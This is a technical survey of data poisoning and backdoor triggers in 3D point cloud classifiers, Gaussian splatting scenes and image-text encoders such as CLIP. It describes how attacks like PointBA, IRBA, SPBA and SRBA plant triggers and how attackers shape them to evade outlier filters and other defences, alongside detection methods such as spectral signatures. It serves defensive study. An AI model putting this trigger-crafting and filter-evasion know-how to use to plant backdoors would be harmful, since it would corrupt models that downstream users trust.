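# Detecting poisoned or backdoored data in learned 3D and multimodal representations

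## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and the 3D representations they target

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model works about as well as a clean one, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since extended them to models that process 3D shapes and driving scenes, to scenes reconstructed from photographs, and to models that learn from pictures paired with text.

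Such attacks are possible because modern networks need more training data than most organisations can collect alone, so trainers accept scans, photographs and captions from many sources, some of which may be hostile. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. Few cases have been documented, though. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists incidents involving an early Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, but none involving 3D data.

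### A classifier of chairs and tables

A company might want to train a network to tell chairs from tables in 3D scans. Each scan is a point cloud, meaning an unordered set of points in space, and comes with a label. The company gathers scans from many contributors, and a dishonest one adds the same small cluster of points beside the chair in a few scans and labels them "table". The company doesn't notice and trains the network on them. The cluster explains the "table" label on these scans and the chairs' shapes don't, so the network learns to associate the cluster with "table" while also learning about legs and seats. The trained network still classifies ordinary chairs correctly, but it labels a chair as a table when the cluster is present.

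The cluster is the trigger, and "table" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants a triggered input to receive. Chairs are the source class, whose members the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The trainer has $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, of which the attacker has altered $M$, so the poison rate is $\epsilon = M/N$. Each altered example has the form $(x_i \cup V,\ t)$, where $V$ is the cluster and $t$ is the target class.

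This example simplifies an experiment by Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. They used ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and one of their attacks made classifiers label chairs as toilets. They added 15 poisoned clouds to 8,843 clean ones, a poison rate of about 0.17%. The resulting PointNet classifiers (a standard design explained below) gave the attacker's label to an average of 94% to 96% of triggered test clouds, depending on the shape of the cluster. Their accuracy on clean clouds averaged 88.6% to 88.7%, compared with 88.5% for an unpoisoned PointNet. In the three attacks where the researchers varied the number of poisoned clouds, eight were enough to bring the success rate above 80%.

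In their experiments, the cluster's location mattered much more than its exact shape, so a search for identical copies of one shape could miss a working trigger. Routine preprocessing did not remove the trigger either. The trainer kept a random half of each cloud's 2,048 points, which leaves roughly a 3% chance of losing every point of a five-point cluster ($0.5^5$) and practically no chance of losing all 32 points of the clusters in the main experiments. Other 3D triggers rotate or bend the object itself instead of adding a cluster.

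The chair example is a dirty-label attack because its label is false. An inspector who looks at the scan and reads "table" has a fair chance of noticing. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. By the standard in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the poisoned examples must look properly labelled to an expert. The attacker might add the cluster to real tables and distort them slightly, so that their shape becomes a poor guide to the label and the network relies on the cluster instead. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice but less effective. In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported success rates above 95% for their dirty-label attack on point clouds and around 50% for the clean-label one.

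*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that some image attacks described as "clean-label" produce examples that do not look natural or properly labelled to a person. In the hidden-trigger attacks described in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), none of the poisoned training examples contains the trigger, so someone searching the data for a repeated pattern would find nothing. Point clouds are hard to inspect by eye in any case, because they are sparse and irregular and people are not used to reading them.

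### Neighbouring problems

An adversarial example attacks a model whose training had not been tampered with. The attacker takes one input, computes a change that makes this particular model err, and submits the result, which leaves no trace in the training set or the network's weights. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. However, a backdoor attacker needs to know much less about the target model. Xiang and colleagues computed adversarial point additions against their own classifier and tried them on separately trained networks of two other designs. The highest success rate over nine class pairs was 45%, and four of the pairs never fooled one of the designs. All 36 of their backdoors had success rates of at least 87%.

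An availability attack also poisons the data, but it aims to make the model useless for everyone. The damage usually shows up in standard performance figures. In 3D reconstruction, however, the attacker may instead try to increase memory use and training time, which accuracy figures do not measure. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one or a few particular scans wrong, and needs no trigger when the model is used.

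Honest mistakes are harder to separate from attacks. An annotator who labels a chair "table" produces the same false label an attacker would, so a detector that looks for point clouds that don't match their labels will flag both. However, the annotator's errors lack a common pattern for the network to learn. Natural contamination can introduce a common pattern without any false labels. Real scans contain noise, missing surfaces and warped shapes, as Li and colleagues point out, and vehicle exhaust can add a stray cluster of points to a driving scan. Such a cluster does little harm if it appears beside objects of every class. If it appeared beside only one class, the network could learn to associate it with that class, as it would an attacker's trigger, and it is unclear whether the two cases can always be told apart.

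### Point clouds, PointNet and LiDAR

A point cloud is a list of coordinates $(x, y, z)$, sometimes with extra values such as colour, laser intensity or surface normals (the direction a surface faces). The list has no meaningful order. A cloud of $n$ points has $n!$ possible orderings, and a classifier has to give the same answer for all of them. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this by running every point through the same small network $h$, which turns it into a vector of $K$ numbers, and then keeping only the largest value in each of the $K$ positions:

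$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) \approx g\big(\max_i h(x_i)\big)$$

PointNet takes the maximum of each feature across all points, so the result does not depend on the order of the points. Another network, $g$, then classifies the resulting vector. PointNet reached 89.2% overall accuracy on ModelNet40, and many later designs build on it. PointNet++ groups neighbouring points and applies PointNet to the groups at successive levels. DGCNN links nearby points into a graph.

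Max pooling keeps only the largest values, so at most $K$ points can supply a maximum. Qi and colleagues call these the critical points. They prove that every cloud $S$ has a critical set $C_S$ and a larger set $N_S$ such that the output stays the same for any cloud that contains $C_S$ and lies inside $N_S$. Removing non-critical points or adding points within $N_S$ therefore changes nothing. A trigger made of added points can alter the prediction only if at least one of them falls outside $N_S$ and replaces a maximum that a point of the object supplied. A handful of added points can therefore change the prediction for a cloud of two thousand.

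Qi and colleagues take the theorem to explain robustness to stray and missing points, which seems right for random noise. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) showed that PointNets are still vulnerable to deliberate corruption. Poisoning goes further because training on the altered clouds affects $h$ and $g$ themselves.

LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving vehicles, produces much larger point clouds. It sends out light pulses and times their return. One sweep covers road, buildings, cars and people, with fewer points on distant objects. The usual task is detection, in which the model must find each object, draw a box around it and name it. A successful attack might make the model miss a car or report one that isn't there. Results on single objects only partly carry over to this setting. Xiang and colleagues tested their attack on KITTI, a set of street scans, but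 they first cut the objects out using the boxes supplied with the data, so their classifier didn't have to find them in the scene. They also merged the classes into "vehicle" and "human". Success rates averaged between 89% and 97%, at a poison rate of about 1.6%. *Mirage* (2026) is a clean-label backdoor against LiDAR object detection itself.

### Radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

A radiance field describes a scene by giving the density at each point in space and the colour seen there from each direction. Software fits the field to photographs and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. Neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, store this description in a neural network's weights. Gaussian splatting, which *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced, stores it as an explicit collection of coloured, semi-transparent blobs.

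The process starts with photographs of a static scene. A step called structure from motion matches details across the photographs, works out where each camera stood, and yields a sparse point cloud as a by-product. Each of those points seeds a 3D Gaussian with a centre $\mu$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that sets its size, stretch and tilt, an opacity $\alpha$, and colour coefficients $c$ that let the colour vary with the viewing angle. To render a view, the software projects the Gaussians onto the image plane and blends them from front to back. It compares each rendered view with the photograph from the same camera position and adjusts all the parameters to reduce

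$$\sum_k \big[(1-w)\,P_k + w\,S_k\big],$$

where $P_k$ measures how far view $k$ differs from its photograph pixel by pixel, $S_k$ measures how far the two differ in local structure, and the weight $w$ sets the balance.

The number of Gaussians also changes during fitting. *Counting Contributions, Not Views* (2026) describes the standard schedule. After a warm-up of 500 iterations, the software adds and removes Gaussians every 100 iterations until halfway through training. It clones or splits a Gaussian if the average gradient of the fitting error with respect to its position is above a threshold (0.0002 by default), and deletes Gaussians with an opacity below 0.005. The photographs therefore determine both how the scene looks and how large the model grows. Fitting still usually starts from points produced by structure from motion, according to *The Role of Initialization in 3D Gaussian Splatting*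 (2026), though newer networks can predict dense starting points directly.

Many classification terms need adjusting here, because there are no classes or labels and the model represents only one place. The poison rate becomes the share of photographs that an attacker has altered. The attacker's goal might be to make a false object appear from one viewpoint, or to inflate the computing bill. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of poisoning any unauthorised change to the learned scene, even one made after fitting has finished. This definition is wider than usual and covers hidden watermarks, which have no trigger of the kind in the chair-and-table example.

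### Image-text encoders

An encoder turns an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that later tasks can use, and the space of such vectors is the model's feature space. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and learned from about 400 million captioned images from the web. Its training is contrastive. Given a batch of $B$ image-caption pairs, the software computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, and pushes up the $B$ true pairs relative to the $B^2 - B$ false ones. For image $i$ the loss is

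$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss penalises near misses, and a matching term does the same for each caption.

The finished model can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a chair" and "a photo of a table" and picking the closest one.

In multimodal data, captions serve as labels. The equivalent of a dirty-label attack pairs a picture of a chair containing a small visual trigger with a caption about a table, while the equivalent of a clean-label attack keeps a caption that fits the picture. Web captions are often loose or wrong, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of an attack than in a curated set of 3D models. A backdoored encoder also puts people other than its trainer at risk, because they download it and build on it without seeing the training data.

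### Four positions for a defender

What a defender can detect depends on what they can access. Surveys of the image literature, including *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), group defences by the stage at which they act. The same grouping works for 3D data.

| Position | What the defender has | What stays out of view |
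|---|---|---|
| Holding the training data | Every example and its label | What a network will learn from them |
| Watching training | The data, plus losses, gradients and weights as they change | How the attacker will use the model later |
| Holding only the finished model | Weights or answers to queries, often a few clean examples | The training data and the true trigger |
| Screening inputs in use | One input at a time, usually with the model's response | Anything the attacker has not yet submitted |

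The company in the chair example holds the training data, so it can compare the chairs and tables with one another and look for clouds that do not fit. Many such methods first train a network on the suspect data and examine its feature vectors, so the first position overlaps with the second. A defender who watches training can look for the clouds that the network learns fastest, since "cluster means table" should be an easier rule to learn than any rule about furniture. One image defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, uses loss to isolate suspect examples and then trains the model to unlearn them.

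A customer who buys the finished classifier has much less information to work with. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) assume a defender like the user of a phone app, who has a small set of clean point clouds and cannot train a comparison model. This defender can search for an added point that makes the classifier mislabel most chairs, but classifiers without a backdoor sometimes have the same weakness.

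A defender who screens inputs may see no sign of a backdoor until an attack is under way, and may then have little time to decide what to do. But only this defender is certain to encounter the real trigger if an attacker uses it. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) adds that screening may identify who is trying to exploit the backdoor. It also argues that defences built for different positions are not directly comparable, though an organisation can run several at once.

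In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them about images. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training and 33% during it, while fewer than 5% work only on the data before training. They think this neglects the stages where a defender could still prevent the harm.

Someone who fits a Gaussian splatting scene from downloaded photographs can inspect the photographs, the camera estimates with their sparse points, the fitting process and the final Gaussians, whereas someone who downloads the finished scene has only the Gaussians. Bui-Huynh and colleagues organise their benchmark around these four kinds of evidence, and they stress that an attack introduced at one stage may leave its clearest trace at a later one.

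### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. Papers differ on which inputs they count. Xiang and colleagues, for example, add the trigger only to test point clouds of the source class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Evaluating a defence requires both numbers, because a defence can lower the attack success rate by ruining the model's performance on all inputs. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defence papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. In their tests on ImageNet-1K, a large image benchmark, only one defence suppressed the attacks while keeping the model useful.

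Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag items that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items flagged. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95TPR is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector flags 95% of poisoned items.

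None of these measures takes account of how rare poison is. Suppose a training set holds 15 poisoned clouds among about 9,800 clean ones, roughly the situation in ModelNet40, and a detector catches 95% of the poison while flagging 5% of the clean clouds. It raises about 14 true alarms and 490 false ones. Under 3% of its alarms are right. In general, with a poison rate $\epsilon$, a true positive rate $T$ and a false positive rate $F$, the share of correct alarms is

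$$\frac{\epsilon T}{\epsilon T + (1-\epsilon)F}.$$

For half the alarms in this example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15%, or one clean cloud in 690. Yet the detector is already excellent by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of clean and poisoned clouds are normally distributed with equal variance.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A trainer who discards every flagged cloud loses 5% of the clean data and keeps, on average, about one poisoned cloud, which may be an excellent result. The false alarms are a much bigger problem for someone who has to inspect 504 clouds by hand or wants to accuse a supplier. The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If one downloaded classifier in a thousand had a backdoor, a test that caught every backdoor but also flagged 5% of clean models would produce about 50 false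 alarms for each true one.

Test sets in this field rarely resemble such conditions. Bui-Huynh and colleagues built 414 poisoned variants from 37 clean scenes, so poisoned scenes outnumber clean ones by eleven to one. AUROC and FPR@95TPR are sensible metrics here because they do not depend on that ratio. But with only 37 clean scenes, each false alarm raises the false positive rate by 2.7 percentage points, so the benchmark is too small to establish a rate near 0.15%.

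Good scores on known attacks do not show how well a detector handles an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. About 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review consider an adaptive attacker, but it is harder to say what a test against one would have to prove. Most of the papers do not discuss how the defence performs on a clean model, which is the first thing a user who screens mostly clean models needs to know.

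## Filtering trigger points by their geometry

The simplest defences for point clouds assume that trigger points lie where points of a natural object would not. In a scan of a chair, for example, points on the legs, seat and back belong to the object, but a cluster floating beside it does not. Under this assumption, a defender can delete out-of-place points before the network processes a cloud, without knowing the trigger or the target class.

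### Statistical outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal is a common cleaning step for point clouds that researchers have adopted as a defence. It has two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a multiplier $m$. For each point $x_i$, the filter computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest points,

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in N_k(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert .$$

It then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these averages over the whole cloud and deletes every point with $d_i > \mu + m\sigma$.

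Suppose a cloud has 99 points on a chair, each an average of 1 cm from its neighbours, and one stray point an average of 10 cm from its neighbours. These 100 average distances have a mean of 1.09 cm and a standard deviation of 0.90 cm. With $m = 2$, the cutoff is about 2.9 cm, so the filter deletes only the stray point.

Now suppose that 95 points are on the chair and the other five form a trigger, about 1 cm from one another and 10 cm from the chair. With $k = 2$, the two nearest neighbours of every trigger point are also trigger points. Each trigger point's average distance is therefore 1 cm, the same as for the chair's points, and the filter deletes nothing. With $k = 10$, four of a trigger point's neighbours are in the trigger and six are on the chair, so its average is $(4 \times 1 + 6 \times 10)/10 = 6.4$ cm. If the chair's own points average 2 cm from their ten nearest neighbours,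 the cutoff is about 4.1 cm and the filter deletes all five trigger points. A compact cluster therefore tends to count as an outlier only if $k$ exceeds the number of points in it. However, raising $k$ can also make the filter delete thin or sparsely scanned parts of real objects, because they too have few close neighbours.

The filter removes points from a cloud but doesn't classify the cloud as clean or poisoned. It may delete points from clean clouds too, so a deletion doesn't show that a cloud was poisoned. A trainer could strip the trigger from every poisoned chair and get a harmless classifier without learning of the attack. The false "table" labels would stay in the training set, and the dishonest contributor could send another batch. The deleted points might help identify the poisoned clouds, since a clean chair should lose scattered points while the poisoned chairs should each lose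 a clump in the same place. But researchers usually report the attack success rate after filtering, which doesn't measure how many poisoned clouds a defender could have identified.

### Ranking points by their influence

A point's distance from its neighbours is only an indirect sign of a trigger. A trigger has to change the classifier's output, so a defender who has the trained classifier can look for the points that the output depends on most. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *PointCVaR*, assign each point a risk,

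$$r_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2 ,$$

which measures how sharply a score $S$ changes when the point moves slightly. The score combines the classifier's loss on its prediction with a term for how unevenly the points are spaced. The full method also computes this gradient for the features that the network's layers give each point, and averages the normalised results.

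In a clean cloud, most points have low risk and a few have high risk. Added trigger points raise the upper tail of this distribution. PointCVaR measures the tail with conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance that averages the risk of the points above a chosen quantile (the riskiest 1%, for example). It then removes points to minimise this average. The exact problem is a linear programme, but sorting the points by risk and deleting those at the top gives nearly the same answer with much less computation. One version deletes 8% of the points in a single pass. Another deletes 5% over 20 rounds, or two or three points per round for a cloud of 1,024, and recomputes the risks each time.

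Repeating the filter made a large difference on PointNet. With a small sphere as the trigger, PointNet classified only 4.1% of triggered ModelNet40 clouds correctly. Statistical outlier removal left this figure unchanged, while a single pass of the filter raised it to 4.7%, five rounds to 35.8% and 20 rounds to 85.7%. Max pooling is a plausible reason, because when the filter deletes the trigger points that supply the maxima, other trigger points can take their place, and their influence shows up only when it is recalculated. On DGCNN, where each point's features also depend on its neighbours, one pass raised accuracy on triggered clouds to 83.7%.

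The 20-round version was less accurate on clean clouds, at 85% compared with 88.5% for the single pass. The classifier relies on some of the riskiest points in a clean cloud. PointCVaR also doesn't identify which clouds are poisoned, since it deletes a fixed share of points from every cloud. Li and colleagues found that a cloud's tail risk was significantly higher with added points than without them, but a defender who screens inputs has no clean copy to compare.

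PointCVaR requires a small number of points to account for most of the trigger's influence, but those points do not have to be in unusual places. A small sphere meets this requirement well.

### Added clusters

The sphere comes from *PointBA*, where Li and colleagues call it the interaction trigger because it imitates a second object close to the first. Later papers call the attack PointBA-I. PCBA, the cluster attack by Xiang and colleagues, differs mainly in using a separately trained classifier to help choose the cluster's location. Both attacks fit the geometric assumption, yet the reported effectiveness of outlier removal against PointBA-I ranges from almost no effect to complete success.

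The filter's settings and the size of the cluster explain much of this disagreement. In *PointBA*, the sphere could contain up to 5% of a cloud's 1,024 points, or about 51. The filter settings came from DUP-Net, a 2019 defence against adversarial examples that deletes outliers and then uses a network to add points back. With those settings ($k = 2$), the filter had practically no effect on the attack, and even $k = 20$ lowered the success rate by only about 8%. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) used a ball of only about ten points and a filter with $k = 30$ that deleted the 100 most isolated points. This filter reduced the success rate on PointNet++ from 100% to 17.2%.

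*iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) tested both kinds of filter on a ball of about 20 points. Deleting every point with fewer than 50 points within a fixed radius lowered the attack's success rate to zero, while DUP-Net left it at 100%. Gao and colleagues reported only 14.4% after DUP-Net, probably because they ran its upsampling network after their own stronger outlier filter.

The filter's timing also matters. Running it during training can prevent the network from learning the trigger. If it runs only when the classifier is in use, the network already associates the cluster with the target class, and a few surviving points may be enough to activate the backdoor. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, filtered only at this later stage. They set $k = 40$ for a cluster of about 31 points, but filtering only reduced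 PointBA-I's success rate from 98.9% to about 76%.

An attacker who expects a filter can also shape the cluster to pass it. Xiang and colleagues tested PCBA against DUP-Net's outlier step, which they describe as a point-cloud anomaly detector. It deletes points whose average distance to their two nearest neighbours is more than 1.1 standard deviations above or below the mean, so it also removes points packed too closely. If the distances were normally distributed, this rule would delete about 27% of the points in every clean cloud.

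The researchers compared a plain sphere of fixed size with three kinds of cluster that they spaced to match the object's own points. On PointNet, the plain sphere's success rate fell from 92–95% to 2–63% across seven ModelNet40 class pairs. The matched clusters succeeded at least 80% of the time for every class pair and all three classifier designs.

Very small clusters did worse. After random sampling halves each cloud, a five-point trigger keeps fewer than three points with probability $(1 + 5 + 10)/32 = 0.5$. If only one or two points remain, their two nearest neighbours include points on the object, and the filter usually deletes them. Success rates stayed above 80% for clusters of 15 or more points.

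These results show that an attacker can defeat a filter with $k = 2$, but the same clusters might not survive $k = 30$. About 16 trigger points remain after sampling, so many of each trigger point's 30 neighbours would be on the object. Matching the spacing inside the cluster would then help the attacker less, although a cluster placed close to the object might still pass.

### Triggers that move the object's own points

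An attacker can avoid adding points. PointBA-O, the orientation trigger in *PointBA*, rotates the whole object by a small angle, typically 10° about the vertical axis. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so each $d_i$ stays the same and an outlier filter deletes the same points as it would from the unrotated object.

Random rotation during training, which many trainers already use to improve accuracy, works much better. When Gao and colleagues tested a 10° trigger, the attack's success rate was 97.5% with random rotations of up to 10°, 11.7% with up to 20°, and 3.4% with up to 360°. With a wide enough range, clean clouds also appear at the trigger's angle with their correct labels, so the network can't use the angle as a sign of the target class. Li and colleagues found that the rotation must be about the right axis.

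Gao and colleagues designed their own attack, IRBA, to be harder to reproduce by chance. It rotates and scales the cloud slightly around several anchor points and blends the results, so the object bends smoothly. Neighbouring points move together, which leaves few outliers. In one study, 20 participants rated how likely it was that ModelNet10 clouds had been modified, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clouds with the added ball scored 4.8, and IRBA clouds scored 2.2. When the trainer applied random deformations of the same kind without knowing the attacker's settings, the attack still succeeded between 55% and 91% of the time. IRBA's deformation is harder for the trainer to cover than a rotation about a known axis because it depends on many settings at once rather than a single angle.

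iBA uses the errors of a reconstruction network as its trigger. An autoencoder compresses a cloud into a vector and rebuilds the shape by folding a flat grid. The rebuilt object looks almost the same, but it has faint grid-like textures and distortions that a classifier can learn to associate with the target class. The points still lie on something very close to the original surface, and the exact changes differ from object to object. On DGCNN, Bian and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.9% after their radius-based outlier filter and 89.7% after DUP-Net.

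Feng and colleagues' attack, SPBA, divides the cloud into small patches and changes the fine detail of only those where the curvature varies most. Displaced points would stand out on a smooth vase, but among the flowers in it they look like ordinary irregularities, so it is hard to define where points should not be. SPBA succeeded on 98.0% of triggered clouds with PointNet++, and the average distance between original and altered clouds was about 37 times smaller than for PointBA-I. Outlier removal had little effect. SPBA assumes the attacker controls training as well as the data, so it mainly threatens people who use a model someone else has trained.

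Methods that rank points by influence also have difficulty with these triggers. Bian and colleagues marked the points with the largest effect on the classifier's loss. The marked points revealed PointBA-I's ball, but for iBA they were spread over the object. Feng and colleagues found that the influential points under SPBA resembled those in a clean model. These visual comparisons did not test PointCVaR, but they suggest that deleting the riskiest 5% of points would not reliably remove either trigger.

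### Triggers outside the coordinates

Many classifiers use each point's extra channels $f_i$, such as its surface normal or laser intensity, as well as its position $p_i$. In SRBA, the attack proposed by Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, the trigger is a constant shift $s$ in these channels for some of the points:

$$(p_i, f_i) \rightarrow (p_i, f_i + s).$$

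A final step keeps the values within their usual range. Each class has a characteristic distribution of surface normals and intensities, and the researchers reasoned that networks learn these along with the shapes. At a poison rate of 5%, SRBA succeeded more than 94% of the time on six classifier designs and three datasets.

SRBA moves no points, so any function of the coordinates alone, such as distance, density or curvature, gives the same result with or without the trigger. A person looking at the shape sees no difference either, and no filter that uses only coordinates can detect the trigger. Coordinates could still help expose the attack during training, because SRBA is a dirty-label attack and a chair labelled "table" still has the shape of a chair. But this would reveal the false label rather than the trigger, and inputs to a trained classifier have no labels to check.

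Ning and colleagues compared SRBA with four earlier triggers on a classification task built from KITTI's street scans. They trained PointNet with 5% of the data poisoned and added preprocessing steps one after another during training. Outlier removal used $k = 30$ and $m = 2$. The table shows attack success rates (%) for selected combinations, and its last column shows the range of clean accuracy (%) across the five attacks.

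| Steps applied during training | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | iBA | SRBA | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91 | 62.76 | 74.26 | 86.05 | 98.68 | 85.7–86.8 |
| Outlier removal | 0.03 | 61.65 | 70.81 | 75.36 | 99.16 | 83.5–86.2 |
| Outlier removal and rotation up to 20° about one axis | 0.37 | 1.00 | 70.69 | 75.90 | 99.48 | 84.3–85.7 |
| The above and rotation up to 360° about all axes | 4.26 | 1.31 | 50.31 | 11.07 | 99.76 | 76.0–80.4 |
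| All seven steps | 4.47 | 1.52 | 21.56 | 3.82 | 99.57 | 74.2–80.4 |

Outlier removal almost eliminated PointBA-I but did little to the other triggers. Adding limited rotation then stopped PointBA-O. IRBA and iBA withstood both steps but weakened once the trainer rotated objects freely, and further after scaling, shifting, randomly dropping and jittering points. SRBA's attack success rate stayed near 99% throughout, as expected, because these steps act on point positions.

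The first two steps reduced clean accuracy only slightly, usually by one or two percentage points. Free rotation reduced it much more, and all seven steps together reduced it by 6 to 12 points, depending on the attack. Street objects are usually upright, so a network trained on freely rotated ones probably loses a useful cue. Leftover poison may also contribute, because when the filter deletes PointBA-I's ball, it leaves an ordinary cloud with a false label, and 5% of the training set has such labels. The comparison includes no unpoisoned classifier trained with the same steps, so it can't separate the two effects.

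The percentages also don't carry over directly to other settings. When Gao and colleagues applied a similar set of seven steps to PointNet++ on ModelNet10, IRBA still succeeded 47.5% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 90.7%. Bian and colleagues reported that iBA succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on DGCNN after each individual step, but they rotated objects by at most 10°. They also found PointNet less sensitive to their trigger than newer designs. A claim that a trigger is "robust to preprocessing" may therefore apply only to mild steps used separately.

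A defender who suspects SRBA has to examine or disturb the extra channels. Ning and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to them, simulating a defender who knows about the attack but not the size of the shift or how many points it affects. When they added noise to the trained classifier's inputs, both the attack success rate and clean accuracy fluctuated widely over 100 repetitions. The noise worked only when it happened to roughly cancel the shift.

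Adding noise during training had a more consistent effect. With 200 to 800 shifted points per cloud, the attack succeeded 73% to 82% of the time on ModelNet10 and 83% to 84% on KITTI, compared with about 99% on both without the defence. When the attacker shifted 1,024 points, the rates fell to 39% and 33%. The researchers call the defence ineffective, which is fair when the attacker chooses a better number of points to shift, but it did weaken the attack, and clean accuracy on KITTI stayed close to 86%.

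Adding noise can disrupt a trigger but doesn't detect it, and Ning and colleagues did not test a detector that inspects the channels for tampering. They measured how far the attack moves a cloud's distribution of points from the original, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the work needed to turn one distribution into the other. On ModelNet10, SRBA's distance was 2.92, more than three times PointBA-I's 0.94, although a person would notice only PointBA-I's change to the shape. With a weaker shift, the distance fell to 0.73 and the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. A defender could not measure these distances without the original clouds, which they do not have, but could compare the channels of clouds that share a label.

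Surface normals can be checked more directly. A normal should be perpendicular to the surface around its point, so a defender can re-estimate it from the coordinates and either compare the result with the supplied value or replace that value. Laser intensity can't be recomputed from the coordinates because it also depends on the material. A defender who doesn't trust it can drop the channel, which removes the trigger but also whatever benefit the classifier got from intensity.

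## Finding poisoned samples in a model's feature space

Geometric filters can't find a trigger that bends the whole object slightly or changes only the laser intensity. But any working trigger has to change what the network computes, or the network couldn't learn to associate it with the target class. A defender who has the training data can therefore train a network on it and use the feature vectors to look for poisoned point clouds.

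This approach assumes latent separability. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) define this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* as poisoned and clean samples with the target label forming separate clusters in feature space, while each other label has a single cluster. In the chair-and-table example, the label "table" covers real tables and a few chairs with the added points. The network recognises the tables by their tops and legs and the chairs by the added points, so it may give the two groups quite different feature vectors despite giving them the same label.

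Qi, Xie and colleagues offer two explanations for the separation. The trigger's signal has to outweigh everything about the object that suggests "chair", so it dominates the feature vector. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, in which case nothing in training pushes it to represent the two groups alike. They found the separation in a range of existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

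### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this observation into a filter. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes each sample's feature vector $R(x_i)$ from one of the later layers. For each label, the defender subtracts the mean vector $\bar R$ and finds the top right singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix, which is the direction in which these samples vary most. Each sample's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

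$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

If the defender believes there are at most $B$ poisoned samples, the filter removes the $1.5B$ highest-scoring samples from every class. The defender then trains a network from scratch on the rest.

The method works only if $v$ points towards the poisoned group. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned samples among those with a given label, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean feature vectors of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the mixture is

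$$\Sigma = (1-p)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + p\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variance $p(1-p)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line between the two means and none perpendicular to it. The top singular vector turns towards that line only if the added variance exceeds the ordinary variation within the class.

Suppose the trigger shifts poisoned features by 5 along an axis where both groups have a variance of 1, and the largest variance along any other axis is 2. At $p = 10\%$, the variance along the trigger's axis is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 25 = 3.25$, so the filter picks this axis. At $p = 1\%$, the variance is only about 1.25, so the filter picks the other axis, where clean and poisoned samples look the same. The filter switches between the two axes at about $p = 4.2\%$.

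| Poisoned share of the label | Variance along the trigger's axis | Axis the filter picks | Mean score, clean | Mean score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 | Other | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.25 | Trigger | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 67% | 6.56 | Trigger | 12.1 | 3.8 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned samples are still five standard deviations from the clean ones, so a defender who knew the right axis could separate them almost perfectly. The filter fails because it uses the wrong axis. At 67%, it finds the right axis but removes the clean samples, because the poisoned majority pulls the mean towards itself and the clean samples get the highest scores.

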